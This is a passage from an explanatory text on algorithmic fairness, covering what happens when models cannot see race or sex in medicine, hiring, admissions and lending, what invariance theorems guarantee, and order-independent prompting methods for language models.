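A designer can estimate m(x, a) by training a model to predict the outcome from x and the hidden attribute a, and π(x) by training another to predict a from x. Both estimates can then be used in the formula. Errors in the first model can make the groups appear to differ when they don't, so the designer should also run a direct test on records kept out of training. The test replaces each of the first model's predictions with π(x)m(x, 1) + (1 − π(x))m(x, 0), which doesn't depend on a, and measures how much the squared error rises.

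The same approach works for the order of a list. The designer trains an ordinary network, runs it on many orders of each list and averages each applicant's scores, giving more weight to more common orders. If the averaged network is about as accurate as the original on new data, an equivariant architecture should lose little. Measuring how much the output changes with the order is not enough, because a network can be sensitive to order even when a symmetric solution is optimal, as was the case for the auction network tested by Rahme and colleagues.

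A designer should also look for differences between parties that are missing from the inputs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies*, give the example of estimating two quantities from noisy measurements. If the quantities have variances 4 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, the best estimates are 0.8 times the first measurement and 0.5 times the second. A network that ignores the order of the measurements cannot match each factor to the right one.

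Zhao and colleagues prove that adding suitable information about position to each item makes the best policy equivariant again. An employer, for example, could add the date of each application. The network would then regain the accuracy it lost, but the order of arrival could again affect its decisions. The employer would therefore need to decide whether the date is a legitimate reason to prefer one applicant over another.

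## What happens to accuracy and group disparities when a model cannot see race or sex?

Leaving race or sex out of a model usually changes its overall accuracy very little, but it can either narrow or widen the gaps between groups. Critics of blinding cite cases where it leads to worse decisions for the people it should protect, while defenders cite cases where it makes selection rates more equal with almost no loss of accuracy. The result depends largely on how outcomes differ between people from different groups whose other features match. That difference also determines how much error blinding adds.

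### One diabetes score for everyone

Early treatment of type 2 diabetes works better, but testing costs money and time, so it is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated this risk from a US health survey of about 18,000 adults. One model used only age and body mass index (BMI), and the other also used race and ethnicity. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Two hypothetical patients illustrate the errors:

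| | Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk without race | 1.15% | 1.9% |
| Actual rate among such patients | About 2% | 1.3% |
| Recommendation without race | No test | Test |
| Recommendation with race | Test | No test |

When the model cannot see race, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients take one that isn't worth its cost.

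Adding other information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues gave the model family history, waist size, income and several other features, but the errors persisted. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes a diabetes model built on the records of 477,558 patients. Without ethnicity, it too underestimated the risk for Asian patients, who made up only 2.1% of the sample.

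### Large errors in risk, small losses in benefit

Coots and colleagues also calculated how much patients lose from errors in the diabetes scores. They set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70, so a person with risk p gains 70p − 1 from a test. The gain is zero at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. If a test costs $100, the Asian patient in the table loses about $40 by missing it (70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4), and the White patient loses about $9 by taking it.

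Most people are far enough from the threshold to get the same recommendation from both models:

| | Same recommendation with or without race | Average gain from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

Across the whole population, the average gain is about $1.50 per person, but the losses from blinding are unevenly distributed. Only 16% of Asian patients get a different recommendation, so blinding costs each patient in that 16% nearly $50. That is half the price of a test, but small compared with the $7,000 benefit of detecting a case.

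The same pattern holds for other diseases. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), at least 95% of people got the same decision for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer whether or not the model used race. For heart disease, a model without race gave a benefit equivalent to correctly treating 388 cases per 10,000 people, and including race added 2 more. The researchers assumed that the existing models with race were accurate, and got predictions without race by averaging those models' predictions over race instead of training new models.

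Using race in the model matters more when care is scarce. If only the 25% of people at highest risk of heart disease could get statins, using race would raise the benefit per 10,000 Black patients by about 80, from 533. The cutoff would then be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so a patient who wrongly fell below it would lose much more than if statins were not scarce.

When the benefit of using race is small, other considerations may outweigh it, such as the risk of reducing patients' trust or encouraging doctors to treat race as a biological category. An older set of equations for heart-disease risk used race, but the American Heart Association's newer calculator, PREVENT, does not. According to *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine*, it uses a patient's zip code to estimate social deprivation instead. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move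 Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor supports the change and describes how awkward it is to have to ask patients their race or guess it.

### How hiding sex can reduce the number of women hired

Suppose ten men and five women apply to a company. Many of the women have worked part-time or taken leave, so their years of experience understate their skills. Men are suitable for the job if they have at least 6 years of experience, and women if they have at least 4.

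| Years of experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 suitable | None |
| 6 | 2 suitable | 1 suitable |
| 5 | 2 unsuitable | 1 suitable |
| 4 | 2 unsuitable | 1 suitable |
| 3 | 2 unsuitable | 1 unsuitable |
| 2 | None | 1 unsuitable |

A model that uses sex can select all seven suitable people, of whom three, or 43%, are women. A model that doesn't use sex has to give everyone with the same experience the same answer. At 4 and 5 years of experience, there are two unsuitable men for each suitable woman, so the model is most accurate if it rejects everyone at those levels. It therefore selects four men and one woman, which reduces the women's share to 20%, and its only two mistakes are rejecting the other two suitable women.

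Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, found the same effect in a larger set of simulated applicants, about two-thirds of them men. Their original model deducted points from men to compensate for men's greater experience. When they removed sex from the model, women's share of those selected fell from 27% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%.

Removing sex has the opposite effect if the model would otherwise use it to deduct points from women. Suppose, for the same fifteen applicants, that everyone with at least 4 years is suitable, but past managers hired women only if they had at least 6. A model trained on those decisions with sex as an input selects eight men and one woman. A model trained without sex selects everyone with at least 4 years, eight men and three women, so the women's share rises from 11% to 27%. The blind model makes two errors when measured against the managers'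 decisions, but both are selections of suitable women whom the managers would have rejected.

Blinding can also affect who is selected by changing which applicants look unusual. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested an algorithm that gives a bonus to applicants with unusual characteristics in order to learn more about them. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender shifted its selections towards Asian applicants. Being Asian was common in the data, but these applicants' work and educational backgrounds were less common, so they seemed more unusual once the algorithm could not use race.

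### College admissions and causal definitions of fairness

Hiding race from an admissions algorithm can make it harder for a college to achieve both good academic results and diversity. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compared algorithms with and without access to race, using data about real students. In each case, 14% of the admitted students had a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by the algorithm without race and 19% of those admitted by the algorithm with it. The algorithm without race rated some Black students as likely to get low grades when they were actually among the least likely to do so.

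*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports similar evidence from earlier research at a selective US college. The research found that removing race from an algorithm for ranking applicants made the top of the ranking less diverse without meaningfully improving academic merit. Removing race also made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved a more general result about rules that restrict decisions in other ways. They considered a college with a fixed number of places and decision-makers who value each applicant by

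u = chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0).

Each decision-maker can give diversity a different weight λ, as long as it isn't negative. The theorem covers three types of rule:

- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
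- Conditional principal fairness makes a similar comparison, but among applicants who also match on whether they would graduate if rejected.
- Path-specific fairness requires that admission rates stay the same if race changes along chosen causal paths, for example through its effect on schooling and then test scores. Counterfactual fairness is the version that includes every path.

For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these rules is strongly Pareto dominated. This means there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every decision-maker would prefer, whatever their λ.

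The proof for counterfactual equalized odds starts from the fact that an efficient policy has one cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it. The rule requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, so one group's cutoff determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both cutoffs. But the rule also requires equal admission rates among those who would not graduate, and the cutoffs meet that requirement only by coincidence.

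The researchers illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. One group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its average preparation and test scores. For each rule they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

In this example, counterfactual fairness permits only a lottery. The applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any test score if their race had been different, and the rule requires their chance to equal an average of the chances at all those scores in the other group. Since no chance is higher than this applicant's, the average can equal it only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. Everyone else in the applicant's own group must also have a chance equal to an average over the other group, so all applicants have the same chance. The college could avoid a lottery if a change of race always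 shifted scores by the same amount, because it could then set cutoffs for the two groups that differ by that amount.

The theorem assumes that decision-makers rank applicants within each group the same way and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' values vary continuously, without large numbers tied at the same value. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who objects in principle to treating races differently, because it assumes decision-makers care only about who is admitted. It also doesn't cover plain blinding, which restricts a model's inputs but not the indirect effects of race.

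### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make the case for blinding. Model multiplicity means that several models can be almost equally accurate but make different decisions. In one example, they used education to predict which people in New York earn at least $50,000, with and without sex as a second input:

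| | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men predicted to earn at least $50,000 | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| Women predicted to earn at least $50,000 | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 69.9% |

When the model could use sex as an input, it required an associate's degree from men but a master's from women. Removing sex changed the gap from 26.5 points in favour of men to 6 points in favour of women, who had advanced degrees more often than men.

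These models used logistic regression, which adds up points for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The deduction for being a woman is the same for every woman, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of her total. A deduction of 0.75 would lower a probability of 95% to 90%, but it would lower 68% to 50%. A modest difference among people with strong records therefore becomes a large one near the 50% cutoff, where it changes decisions.

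The choice of logistic regression accounts for only part of the gap. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible type of model, also used sex and selected 38.9% of men and 21.2% of women, a gap of 17.7 points. That is about two-thirds of the gap with logistic regression.

Accuracy can stay almost the same because many decisions are close calls. Suppose women are half the population, and a fifth of them each have a 48% chance of earning at least $50,000. Switching the prediction for this group from no to yes raises its error rate from 48% to 52%. Because the group is 10% of the population, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4 percentage points, while the selection rate for women rises by 20 points.

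Höltgen and Oliver turned this into a general bound. If everyone's chance of a positive outcome is at least c away from 50%, a model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible can differ from the best model on at most ε/(2c) of the population. In the example, ε is 0.004 and c is 0.02, which gives the same 10%. The gap between groups can change by at most this share divided by the smaller group's share of the population.

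They then compared models with and without a protected attribute on US income and employment data and on Swiss data about jobseekers, with more than three million records in the largest dataset. Leaving out the attribute reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and sometimes increased it. It also reduced the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%. The gap shrank most with logistic regression for income and with boosted trees for employment, both when the attribute was sex.

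### The job-training programme

Austria's employment service developed an algorithm to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Only people with medium chances would get expensive training. The published model deducted points for being a woman, and deducted more from women, but not men, who had care duties. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the lowest chances. Defenders argued that it reflected real conditions in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, the service had still not put it into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote their paper.

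They did not have the Austrian data, so they recreated the design with Swiss records. The table shows who would miss out on training because the model gave them less than a 25% chance of working for at least six of the next 24 months. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who works that long above a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

| Model | Men excluded | Women excluded | Ranking accuracy |
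|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 1.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 1.7% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 3.9% | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees without sex | 4.5% | 6.1% | 69.7% |

The boosted trees had the larger gap and the larger reduction, so the benefit of blinding was not limited to logistic regression. The results don't show whether the programme would work better, because someone with a low chance of finding work may benefit either more or less from training than others.

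### How both sides can be right

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. Höltgen and Oliver generally favour smaller gaps in selection rates if accuracy stays about the same. By that standard, blinding improves diabetes screening. The model with race recommends tests for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. Without race, 14% of Asian patients wrongly miss a test and 9% of White patients take one unnecessarily, so the rates become about 79% and 85%. These errors account for the entire reduction in the gap, from 17 points to 6.

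The two sides agree more about the size of the loss. In both the medical studies and the income example, blinding mostly changes decisions for people near a cutoff, for whom either decision is almost equally good.

Blinding can help one group and harm another in the same dataset. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform that priced them without using race or sex. If the prices had reflected risk accurately, the loans should have been about equally profitable across groups. Instead, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

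The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and sex, which fair-lending law forbids, corrected both errors but raised ranking accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.7%. The change would have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 points and increased the rate for women by 1.5 points. Excluding race and sex therefore made loans cheaper for Black borrowers and more expensive for women, relative to their risk. The researchers inferred race and sex from names, so the exact figures are uncertain.

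*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* also found almost the same ranking accuracy with race (68.2%) as without it (67.7%). Ranking accuracy alone doesn't show whether the risk estimates are too high or too low for a particular group.

Several features of a dataset help to predict what blinding will do:

- Outcomes for people who match on everything else. If women do better than men with the same record, a blind model underrates women. If they do worse, it overrates them and tends to select more of them. If there is no difference, an accurate model doesn't need to know their sex.
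- How the outcomes were recorded. The diabetes data include laboratory results, but hiring records contain managers' judgments. An apparent difference between groups may come from those judgments.
- The number of people near the cutoff, and the reason for the cutoff. Mistakes cost little where the benefits and costs of a decision balance, but they can cost much more where a shortage determines who gets help.
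- Information about the attribute in other inputs. If those inputs almost identify a person's group, removing the attribute itself changes little. In a lending case study, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that including race had little or no effect on fairness or performance.
- What a higher score leads to. A higher estimate of risk gets a patient a useful test, but it gets a borrower a more expensive loan.

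The type of model also matters, as the logistic regression example shows. Höltgen and Oliver recommend examining models both with and without the attribute. A designer can then check whose decisions change and whether the changes are improvements. Removing all traces of the attribute from a model's internal representation is a stronger step, which can create new gaps in error rates when outcomes are more common in one group, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*

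### What people think when they learn the consequences

Most people prefer blinding at first, but many change their minds when they learn that it can harm disadvantaged groups. For *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers surveyed 1,009 people in July 2020, a sample representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked about tools that estimate whether a defendant would be dangerous if released before trial. Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race and 65% one that ignored gender.

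Other participants first read a short argument against blinding. The version about race explained that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let White men go, so the same arrest record may indicate less danger for a Black defendant. The average answer moved close to zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other tool). The researchers found similar shifts among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

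In another version, participants saw how many Black and White defendants each tool would release. Support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants released. When the tool that used race released fewer Black defendants than the one that did not, participants answered almost exactly like those given no information. This suggests that many people oppose using race because they expect it to harm Black defendants.

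Some people object to using race at all. When asked to choose between two reasons for blinding, most participants chose the principle that categorising people by race or gender is wrong over the concern that using these traits could harm disadvantaged groups. But those who chose the principle became more willing to use race if it meant that more Black defendants would be released.

The experiment didn't test how people respond to a balanced debate. The short argument gave only the case for using race or gender, the release figures left out public safety, and participants didn't read about cases like the lending audit, where a model that used race would have approved fewer Black applicants.

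## What exactly does an invariance theorem guarantee?

An invariance theorem guarantees that certain changes to a network's input never change its output, whatever the network has learned. It doesn't guarantee that different groups do equally well or that the output is good. The blind models in hiring and medicine all had this guarantee for race or sex, yet some widened the gaps between groups.

### The theorem and its quantifiers

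Let f_θ be a network with weights θ, and let G be the group of transformations that the designer wants it to ignore, such as all reorderings of a list. The theorem is:

f_θ(g·x) = f_θ(x) for every θ, every x and every g in G.

If the network returns one score per party, the right-hand side is g·f_θ(x) instead.

The theorem holds for every setting of the weights θ, so it still applies after retraining, even if an attacker has tampered with the training data. A test of a finished model covers only its current weights. The theorem also holds for every input x, including applicants unlike anyone in the data.

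Finally, the guarantee holds for every g, so an adversary can study the weights and the applications before choosing the order and still gain nothing. Ordinary language models lack this protection. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. It answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over all orders of the options. An adversary who picked the worst order for each question would reduce this to 23.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

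The theorem compares two inputs under the same weights, but the order of applicants within each training list usually doesn't affect the training of an equivariant network either. If the quantity that training minimises treats all applicants alike, reordering a list together with its correct answers leaves that quantity unchanged for every θ. Its derivatives are unchanged too, so training takes the same steps.

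### Why invariance does not imply demographic parity

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with these points:

| Points | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 |

A model that accepts everyone with at least 5 points does not use the group label, so changing the label on any record leaves the decision the same. The theorem therefore holds exactly, but the model still accepts 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

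If f(x) is the chance that the model accepts someone with features x, a group's acceptance rate is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ p(x | a) f(x), summed over all x.

Invariance ensures that f(x) doesn't depend on a. It doesn't restrict p(x | a), the distribution of features in each group, which is the source of the gap between groups.

The formula also shows that the gap is largest when the model accepts exactly those features that are more common in one of the groups. Only a score of 6 is more common in group 0, by 30 percentage points, so no rule based on the score can have a gap above 30 percentage points. Accepting everyone, or only people with a score of exactly 5, gives a gap of 0, although all these rules have the same structural guarantee.

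### When positions do get equal outcomes

Parity between positions in a list follows if the parties' data are exchangeable. Let X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) be the randomly drawn data of n parties, and let fᵢ(X) be the outcome for position i.

1. Let s be the swap of positions i and j. By equivariance, fᵢ(X) = fⱼ(s·X), because the party that was in position i is now in position j and keeps its outcome.
2. By exchangeability, s·X has the same distribution as X, so fⱼ(s·X) has the same distribution as fⱼ(X).
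3. Therefore fᵢ(X) and fⱼ(X) have the same distribution, and positions i and j have the same acceptance rate.

The proof for the pursuit teams trained with Fair-E relied on this argument.

Neither condition is enough alone. The unrepaired scoring layer from the hiring example is not equivariant, because it gives a bonus to the last slot. If the employer lists Ada, Ben and Cleo in random order, the data are exchangeable, but the applicant in the last slot wins in four of the six orders. The random order gives each applicant the same chance of getting the bonus, but Cleo, who has fewer points than Ben, wins in two of the six orders because she comes last.

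An equivariant network that always picks the applicant with more points can still pick one position more often if the data aren't exchangeable. For example, lists of two applicants might have the points (4, 5), (5, 6) or (6, 4), each a third of the time. Both positions have a 4, a 5 and a 6 equally often, but the second position wins in two of the three lists. Exchangeability is a property of the joint distribution, so checking each position separately can't establish it.

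Drawing the order at random makes positions exchangeable, but there is no similar remedy for race or sex. The same derivation would give demographic parity if swapping the groups left the distribution of features unchanged, but that requires the groups to have the same distribution of features already.

### How Set-Based Prompting hides the order of options

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) showed how to give existing language models an invariance guarantee without retraining them. Its method, Set-Based Prompting, ensures that the order of chosen pieces of text, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, does not affect a model's output.

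A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores a list of numbers for each. Its attention layers update token i with a weighted sum over tokens:

Σ M(i, j) α(i, j) W(xⱼ + p(i, j)), summed over j.

Here xⱼ is the list for token j, W is a learned matrix and p(i, j) encodes the token's position. The mask M(i, j) is 1 if token i may use token j and 0 otherwise. The weight α(i, j) depends on the two tokens and the position encoding. Since a sum is the same in any order, the order of the tokens can affect the result only through the position encoding and the mask, and the method changes both.

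First, it restarts the position count at the start of each option. Suppose a prompt begins with "Hire", lists the options "Ada" and "Ben Smith", and ends with "now".

| | Hire | Ada | Ben | Smith | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If Ben Smith comes first, ordinary numbering puts the tokens of his name at positions 2 and 3 and Ada's at position 4. With Set-Based Prompting, every token has the same position whichever name comes first.

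Second, it changes the attention mask. In an ordinary model, a token can attend to itself and everything before it, so "Ben" can attend to "Ada" but not the other way round. Set-Based Prompting blocks attention between options, so each one can attend only to the text before the options and its own earlier tokens.

The proof considers three kinds of token:

- A token before the options cannot use them, so their order has no effect on it.
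- A token inside an option uses only the text before the options and its own option. Reordering the options changes none of these tokens or their positions.
- A token after the options can use all of them. Reordering rearranges the terms of its sum, but each term keeps its value, so the total is the same.

The other parts of these models process each token separately, so the argument applies to every layer. Words that the model generates come after the options, so they belong to the last kind of token. Therefore, whatever the model's weights, changing the order of the options doesn't change any part of the answer if the model always picks the most likely next word. If it samples words at random, changing the order doesn't change the probability of any answer.

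The proof works with any mask that treats all the options alike, so it doesn't require blocking attention between them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose to block it because a model never encounters several tokens with the same position number during training. Blocking can also preserve which words belong to which option. Egressy and Stühmer give the example of two sentences, one calling Paris "great" and the other calling London "awful". If every token can attend to every other and the two sentences share position numbers, exchanging "great" and "awful" makes no difference to the model's output. Similarly, the separate sums for experience and test scores did not preserve which score belonged to which applicant.

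### What happened to accuracy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models on CommonsenseQA, a set of 9,741 questions about everyday knowledge, and on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They removed the letters from the answer options and put each option in quotation marks. They ran the ordinary models with the options in the original order and in reverse, which gave each model a range from the share of questions it got right in both orders to the share it got right in at least one.

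On CommonsenseQA, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell inside this range for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, which did worse. This is a lenient test, since the bottom of the range counts only questions the model answered correctly in both orders. The researchers also ran some models on all 24 orders of the MMLU options. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting did as well as a typical order or better. For Llama 3, it did about as badly as the worst order.

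They suggested three reasons for the losses:

- The model does less computation because the mask removes some of the connections between tokens.
- The model has less information when it processes an option because it cannot compare that option with the others.
- The input looks unfamiliar because the model never encountered repeated position numbers in training.

The Llama 3 results on MMLU give some support to the last reason. Normally, the version trained to follow instructions does better than the base version, but with Set-Based Prompting the two were almost equally accurate. The unfamiliar format seems to have cancelled the benefit of the extra training.

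### Training models on the new format

If unfamiliar input is the problem, training on that input should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025) tested this in *Order Independence With Finetuning* on two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In their example of order dependence, the model chooses between three résumés. It picks the right one in the original order, the wrong one in reverse order and the right one again with Set-Based Prompting.

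The result depended on what they trained the models to do. Training that only raised the probability of the correct answer reduced accuracy. A contrastive loss worked much better:

L = max(0, m − (p − n)).

Here p is the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, n is the same quantity for the most likely wrong answer, and m is a required margin, set to 1. The loss is zero only when p exceeds n by at least m. After this training on MMLU questions, both models scored higher on CommonsenseQA with Set-Based Prompting than they had before training, where the earlier score counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly in either of two orders.

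This comparison favours the trained models, because the ordinary ones had no extra training. Egressy and Stühmer made a more even comparison by training both kinds of model on the same questions. Their Set-LLM also uses shared positions and blocks attention between options, but it lets tokens in the rest of the prompt attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The table shows the results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge.

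| | Average over orders | Correct in every order | Runs for four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% | 1 |
| Ordinary model, majority vote over all orders | 58.9% | 58.9% | 24 |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% | 1 |

After some additional training for both kinds of model, Set-LLM had the higher average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons across five models and four sets of questions. In these tests, the guarantee usually did not lower accuracy once the model had trained with it.

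Multiple-choice questions may be an easy case. Brown and McIlroy also divided excerpts from company reports into four groups of five sentences and asked a model to summarise them without using the order of the groups. The summaries were much worse than ordinary ones, and the training didn't help. In their published example, both summaries produced this way covered only one of the four groups. The excerpt also described events in order, from a strong start to the year to the cuts that followed the pandemic, so hiding the order of the groups removed information that a good summary needs.

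*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) provides evidence on the other two reasons for lost accuracy. It applies the method to three small models that process both text and images. In one test, an image and a question about it could change places. Blocking attention between them reduced the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 79.3% to 56.5%. Keeping the shared positions but letting the image and the question attend to each other raised accuracy to 79.9%. Missing connections can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when the pieces depend on each other, though this test cannot separate the effect of lost information from that of lost computation.

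They then trained the modified models to reproduce the ordinary models' answer probabilities, updating only small additions to the attention layers. Averaged over the three models and eight tests, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 53.3% for the ordinary models, 62.5% after the change in structure and 65.6% after training. One model, LLaVA, still had slightly lower average accuracy than before (56.4% instead of 57.1%).

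### Exact arithmetic and real computers

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of a sum can therefore change the result slightly, and many layers can amplify the difference.

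Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA 75 questions with four options each, putting the options in all 24 possible orders. The table shows how often LLaVA gave the same answer in every order.

| | 16-bit arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 49% | 48% |
| Shared positions, no attention between options | 93% | 100% |

Greater numerical precision didn't improve the ordinary model, because its sensitivity came from its structure. In the modified model, 32-bit arithmetic left tiny differences in the probabilities, which could still change an answer if two options were almost tied. Doing the attention calculations in a fixed order, based on the options' content, removed all measured differences even with 16-bit arithmetic.

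### Numbered options and "both of the above"

The theorem guarantees that reordering whole options won't change the model's answer, but this doesn't stop order from mattering if the options contain their own numbers. Given "1. Ada" and "2. Ben", the model would give the same answer if "2. Ben" came first. But an employer who listed Ben first would normally write "1. Ben" and "2. Ada". These options are different text, and the model may prefer whoever has number 1.

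Cheng and colleagues tested an unmodified LLaVA on 191 questions. Its answer was the same in every order of the options for 17% of questions when it had to pick a letter, and for 61% when the options had no letters. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options made their models more accurate in every order, probably because the models had trained on numbered questions. A designer who needs letters in the final output can let the model choose between unlabelled options and have ordinary software add the letter afterwards.

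Words such as "above" cause a different problem, because Set-Based Prompting leaves no option above any other. If the options are "Ada", "Ben" and "both of the above", the text after them can still use all three, so the model could treat the phrase as "both of the others", which means the same in any order.

This stops working with a fourth option, "Cleo". In the order Ada, Ben, "both of the above", Cleo, the phrase means Ada and Ben. If Ben and Cleo swap places, it means Ada and Cleo. The model receives the same set of options both times, so it must return the same answer, even if the phrase is right only in the first order. Writing "both Ada and Ben" instead solves the problem.

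*Prism-1* (2026) describes a more restrictive design, in which a model scores each option using only the question and the option's own text, and no later token combines several options. Adding an option therefore leaves every other score unchanged. This is convenient for long lists, but an option such as "none of the others" would get the same score whether or not one of the others was correct.

### Debates between language models

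In a debate between language models, the models, called agents, answer a question, criticise one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. If the same agent is always at the centre of the discussion, its mistakes can spread to the rest. *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses a new pattern of who criticises whom before each round. It is more likely to choose patterns in which confident agents criticise uncertain ones that disagree with them, and less likely to choose patterns that give a large role to agents that are unsure or have already had a lot of influence.

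These calculations don't use an agent's number. The paper's first theorem is that renaming the agents renames the possible patterns in the same way and doesn't change their probabilities. This holds for every state of the debate and every renaming, but it depends on two conditions that are easy to miss.

The first requirement is that the list of candidate patterns include every renamed version of each pattern. The experiments instead use a limited pool. If the software draws the pool uniformly at random, as the paper's appendix describes, the theorem still holds for the probabilities before the draw. If the software took the first few patterns from a fixed list, some agents could keep an advantage.

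The second concerns the debate as a whole. A symmetric choice of critics makes the debate symmetric only if the agents also respond symmetrically. Each agent in the experiments receives two critiques, and an ordinary language model may respond differently depending on which comes first in its prompt. Set-Based Prompting could prevent this.

Another theorem in the paper shows that making any method of choosing critics symmetric, by averaging it over all renamings of the agents, leaves expected accuracy unchanged. The theorem assumes that the agents' starting states are exchangeable, that the agents respond symmetrically and that the final vote ignores their names. Averaging likewise leaves revenue unchanged in Qin and colleagues' auctions.

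The experiments fit this result. Averaged over six models and four sets of questions, PEAR answered 74.8% correctly. Two simpler methods that also treat all agents alike, letting everyone criticise everyone and choosing critics at random, both scored 69.0%. Debates with a fixed star, ring or chain structure scored between 67% and 68%. Most of PEAR's advantage must therefore come from its use of confidence and disagreement rather than from treating agents alike.

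### Training that starts fair and tries to stay fair

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, make a promise that sounds similar but has a different quantifier. They call a network individually fair if

f_θ(x, s₁) = f_θ(x, s₂) for every x and all values s₁ and s₂ of the sensitive attribute.

This guarantee covers every input, but only for particular weights θ, because the network receives the attribute and could use it with other weights. The method therefore has to keep the weights fair throughout training.

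The method starts from a network that is already fair. A network with all its weights set to zero would qualify because it gives everyone the same answer, but it can hardly learn. The researchers instead used small random weights and checked the result with a verification program. For income data, the program divided the possible inputs into 16,000 regions and proved in 38 minutes that the network was fair in all of them. An already trained network was much harder to check. After 178 minutes, the program had examined only 21 regions, finding violations in 15 and reaching no conclusion in 6.

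During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's recorded attribute with a different value. The probability of replacement is meant to make the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average. In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun claim only that the network after one update is "expected to be individually fair". Their argument uses an approximation for small updates and assumes that random variation becomes negligible. They then state, without further proof, that training is "guaranteed" to preserve fairness.

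A small example shows why the stronger statement doesn't follow. Suppose a network's score is wx + vs, where s is −1 for men and +1 for women, and v starts at 0, so sex has no effect. During training, a fair coin toss replaces s for each of 64 people. In the first step, each person's error moves v by the same amount, up if the toss gives +1 and down if it gives −1. The expected change in v is zero, but the actual change is zero only if the tosses split 32 to 32, which has a probability of about 10%. Otherwise v is no longer zero, and sex can decide the outcome for anyone close enough to the cutoff.

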